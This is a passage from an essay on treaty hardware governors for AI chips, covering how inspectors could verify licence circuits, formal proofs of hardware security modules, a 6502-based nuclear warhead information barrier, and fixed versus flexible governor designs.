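The number of different circuit designs is a better measure of the inspectors' work than the number of transistors. At six transistors per bit, a common figure for working memory, Clause B's 721 hourly counters need about 415,000 transistors, ten times as many as one of Petrie's blocks. But the memory cells are all alike, so inspectors need to understand only one cell and then confirm that a scan shows the same pattern 69,216 times. Petrie and Aarne similarly suggest that physical irregularities might be easier to find in FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can configure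 after manufacture, because their structure is more uniform.

Petrie's block has not been built, but its design shows that a licence that counts down can fit into a very small circuit if the issuer keeps the long-term record. The block has no calendar clock, no FLOP meter for the whole chip and no memory that survives a power cut, so its size does not indicate how large a governor that applies Clause B by itself would be.

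The small size also understates how much inspectors would have to examine. Petrie would have auditors check the layout of the whole AI chip, a commercial design with 80 billion transistors, to confirm that every path for computation or data passes through several blocks. They would also take apart a sample of finished chips. The FlexHEG design tries to avoid inspecting the AI chip's design by treating the chip as a black box.

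Petrie also sketches blocks that omit the parts hardest to check. One replaces the random number generator with the block's own ID and a licence counter made of antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage permanently connects. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 antifuses.

Another design uses no cryptography. The block and the issuer share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal 50 that the block chooses at random. After 100 licences, the owner could know half the secret and would need about 2²⁵ guesses to forge the next licence, which would take roughly a year at one guess per second. This design removes most of the block's circuitry but puts a secret on the chip that somebody with the right equipment could read.

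The random numbers are also a concern for the state that owns the chips, because nobody can tell a random number from encrypted data by looking at it. Petrie estimates that a chip's requests total about 10 kB. If 100,000 chips each sent that much every day, a sabotaged design could leak up to 1 GB a day. Leaking the Llama model's 810 GB of weights at that rate would take a little over two years.

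### What proofs can replace

A machine-checked proof can establish that a design meets its specification, so inspectors don't have to read every line. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the central program of an operating system. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), seL4 was the first general-purpose kernel with a full proof that its code, roughly 10,000 lines of C, meets its specification. Later proofs covered the compiled program and the flow of information between programs. The states could run the governor's software on such a kernel. But the proof applies only to the kernel, so the governor's software could still add up the wrong number of hourly counters.

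*Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (2017) gives an idea of the effort. A separation kernel keeps programs on the same processor from interfering with each other. Proving that information couldn't leak between them took about 12 person-months, around 1,240 lines of specification and 7,800 lines of proof. The proof covered only the specification, so proving working code would have taken longer. About 5,000 lines of the proof were reused for the next, more detailed level of the specification, which suggests that later proofs, like later stateful rules, can take less work than the first.

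A governor needs proofs that include the hardware. In *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2022) presented Knox, a method for verifying hardware security modules, which are separate devices that handle a computer's most sensitive operations. In three case studies, they verified all the hardware and software and ruled out leaks through the time an operation takes.

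A later framework, Parfait, is designed to scale better. Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues used it in *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* to prove that a digital-signature module leaks nothing beyond what a 40-line specification allows. The module has 2,300 lines of code and 13,500 lines of Verilog, a language for describing circuits.

This is probably the verified system closest to a treaty governor. If both states trust the proof checker, their engineers can argue about 40 lines instead of 15,800. The same hardware can serve more than one purpose. *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, a thesis on the same work, reports several modules, including one that protects passwords, built on two processor designs.

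However, the proof covers only the Verilog. Inspectors still have to confirm that the factory made that circuit, that a voltage glitch can't disturb it, and that the FLOP meter's readings are accurate. A random number generator complicates the proof, and Zhao (2024), in an MIT thesis, introduced a new definition of security for modules that contain one. Moving the record to the issuer therefore replaces a part that is hard to protect with a random number generator, which is hard to verify.

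AI may greatly reduce the human work that some proofs require. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote cryptographic software and proved parts of it correct. One encryption scheme took about six hours of human supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer. But the proofs for this and the other post-quantum schemes, which are meant to resist quantum computers, rule out only errors such as overflow and reading outside the allotted memory, and don't establish that the program computes the right result. Such a proof could catch a FLOP total that overflows its counter, but it wouldn't catch a program that uses a ring of 30 daily counters when the treaty requires 31.

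### The effort of designing a governor

Petrie and Aarne estimate how much work it would take to develop the full FlexHEG system:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Study of existing network cards | 2–4 |
| Design of the governor | 10–40 |
| Language for describing AI workloads, with checks | About 20 |
| Tools to translate AI programs into that language | About 4 |
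| Basic rules, such as limits on FLOP or connected chips | 4 |
| More sophisticated rules | 10 or more |

Excluding the last row, the total is 42 to 82 person-years. The language and its tools account for 24 of these, and a governor for the five clauses could work without either if it had a reliable FLOP meter.

These estimates are for design. Inspection could take less time, because inspectors start from a finished product, or more, because they are looking for flaws that a skilled opponent may have hidden.

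The states could start with an existing design. Ansari notes that the FlexHEG proposal recommends OpenTitan or Caliptra for the governor. Both are open-source designs for a root of trust, the component on which the rest of a computer's security depends. Aarne and Petrie think open projects like these avoid many of the weaknesses of commercial products, whose makers rush them to market and expect less determined attackers. But such projects usually have few resources, and governments would probably have to fund the extra work.

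Publishing a design lets both states search it for flaws, but they may miss some. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that the designers justify each decision to the other state. If that isn't enough, they suggest that the states design a new governor together.

Their alternative for states that can't cooperate is to put two governors on each chip, one from each side, and to lock the chip if their outputs differ. Each state could then rely mainly on its own governor. Both states would still have to trust the enclosure and the circuit that compares the outputs, and either governor could lock the chip by producing a different output. The circuit also couldn't compare random numbers the way it compares other outputs, because two governors working correctly would generate different ones.

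### Checking warheads with a 1970s processor

Nuclear arms control has faced the same problem for decades. Inspectors need to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, but the radiation they measure could reveal how the warhead works. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement and displays only a pass or a fail.

The host has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors that the host hasn't rigged it. As Glaser told Princeton Engineering (2019), a host who owns the weapon, builds the device and controls its surroundings can make it show a green light every time.

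In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) report that about 30 years of research had produced no system that satisfied both sides. They blame a lack of trust in the electronics. One American prototype used five computers, and its successor ran on Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser's own earlier device ran on Linux.

For their next prototype, they chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with only 4,237 transistors. It is so limited that hiding a program in it would be extremely difficult. It is also implausible that anyone sabotaged the chip back then to defeat a type of inspection that didn't exist yet. Enthusiasts have photographed it and reconstructed the whole circuit, so it may be the best-understood microprocessor.

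The prototype runs on an Apple IIe home computer at about a million clock cycles per second. It records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them into 256 channels by energy, and merges the channels into 12 bins. It then compares the count in each bin, *M*(*i*), with the count from a trusted reference object, *T*(*i*):

χ² = Σ (*M*(*i*) − *T*(*i*))² / *T*(*i*)

The result is larger the more the two objects differ. A measurement takes two to three minutes. Kütt and Glaser tested the device with a cobalt source as the reference and added a weak caesium source to imitate a fake. The results were clearly distinct in 150 measurements of each. The program is about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory.

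The device was not tested on a real warhead. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) points out that no nuclear arms control agreement has been in force since New START expired. States therefore currently have no treaty under which they could try the device.

A 6502 could do the arithmetic for Clause B. It can address 65,536 bytes of memory, enough for the 8.7 kB of counters, and could add them in well under a second. Checking a signature might take minutes, which would be acceptable for a licence that arrives once a day. But the 6502 would be too slow to handle the chip's data. Petrie and Aarne want a governor on the network card to keep up with encrypted traffic of 800 Gbit/s, which is 100,000 bytes per 6502 clock cycle. The 6502 could keep the totals while modern circuits measured and encrypted the data, but the states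 would then have to inspect those circuits too.

Conditions are also harder for a governor, which operates for years in a building owned by the party it restricts, whereas warhead inspectors can supervise a three-minute measurement. A treaty might need millions of governors. Manufacturers still make the 6502, but new chips lack the advantage of age, so inspectors would have to compare samples with the original circuit.

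### General-purpose or minimal governors

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, argues for a more powerful governor. (The longer interim report has nearly the same title.) The memo calls for "maximum flexibility for the decision-makers without retooling the hardware", and therefore for a governor that can run any program. Such a governor might, for example, limit the size of a training dataset, confirm that a developer hasn't used certain kinds of data, or require standard safety tests during training, most of which caps and counters alone could not do.

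The main argument for flexibility is that AI changes faster than hardware. If negotiators found they had built the wrong rule into the circuits, correcting it could take 3.7 to 7.9 years, which is how long Petrie and Aarne estimate it takes new chips to replace old ones at the frontier.

The argument for a minimal governor is that a state won't put a device it can't check inside its most valuable machines. The nuclear experience only partly supports this, because complex devices weren't accepted, but the simple one hasn't been either.

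Some of the disagreement disappears if we consider the processor and its programs separately. The 6502 can run any program that fits in its memory, yet it has about a tenth as many transistors as one of Petrie's blocks, which has only one function. The ability to run any program therefore takes few transistors. Speed adds more to what inspectors must check, and so does the software they have to read.

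A flexible governor also changes when states must inspect. The FlexHEG parts list already includes a clock, a random number generator and secure memory, so a new stateful rule might need only new code. But that code could change anything the governor does, so each state has to inspect it before signing. If a state refuses to sign code it can't fully check, the governor can't be updated in practice.

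If an agreement lasts a few years and sets simple limits, the states have little reason to accept the added burden of flexibility. In a longer agreement, they will almost certainly want to change something.

### Fixed code with adjustable numbers

A compromise is to fix the code and let the states change only its numbers, within agreed ranges. Petrie and Aarne suggest that such changes could need fewer signatures than an update to the whole system. With only two states, both must still sign, because requiring one signature would let either state change the limits for both. The compromise would still reduce inspection, because if inspectors have established that the code works for every permitted value, they need to check only a few numbers for each later change.

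The invented agreement might have these ranges:

| Number | At signing | Permitted range | Effect on the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause A, connected chips | 1,000 | 16 to 100,000 | At least 17 bits |
| Clause B, FLOP limit | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ | Fits in 96 bits |
| Clause B, window | 30 days | 1 to 60 days | 1,441 hourly counters, or 17.3 kB |
| Clause D, term | 90 days | 30 to 180 days | None |
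| Clause E, exempt FLOP | 2 × 10²⁰ | 0 to 5 × 10²⁰ | Fits in 96 bits |

Only the longer window requires noticeably more hardware, since it doubles the memory for the counters. Clause E's ring uses the same window, so it needs the same increase.

Restricting each number to a range can leave a loophole. If the states reduced Clause B's window to one day and left the limit at 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, both numbers would be within their ranges. But a chip can do only 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, so it could never reach the limit. The agreement therefore has to restrict combinations of numbers as well, for example by requiring the limit to stay below 60% of what the chip could do in the window.

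Past changes to real rules suggest how often changing only the numbers would be enough. The recommended increase in the European threshold would change one constant. But after only a year, the US chip export rule needed a new kind of condition, performance per unit of chip area. Counting inference towards a limit on training would also need new code if the governor had been excluding it.

The states can prepare for some changes by including rule forms they don't need yet. Once a governor has the parts for Clause B, a lifetime budget for each chip requires only one more total and a comparison. Inspectors could check the budget rule at the start, and the states could leave it switched off until they agreed on a number. Including Clause C's log as a precaution would take much more work. It would add four parts, one of them a channel for messages between governors, and both states would have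 to inspect and guard that channel even if they never used it.
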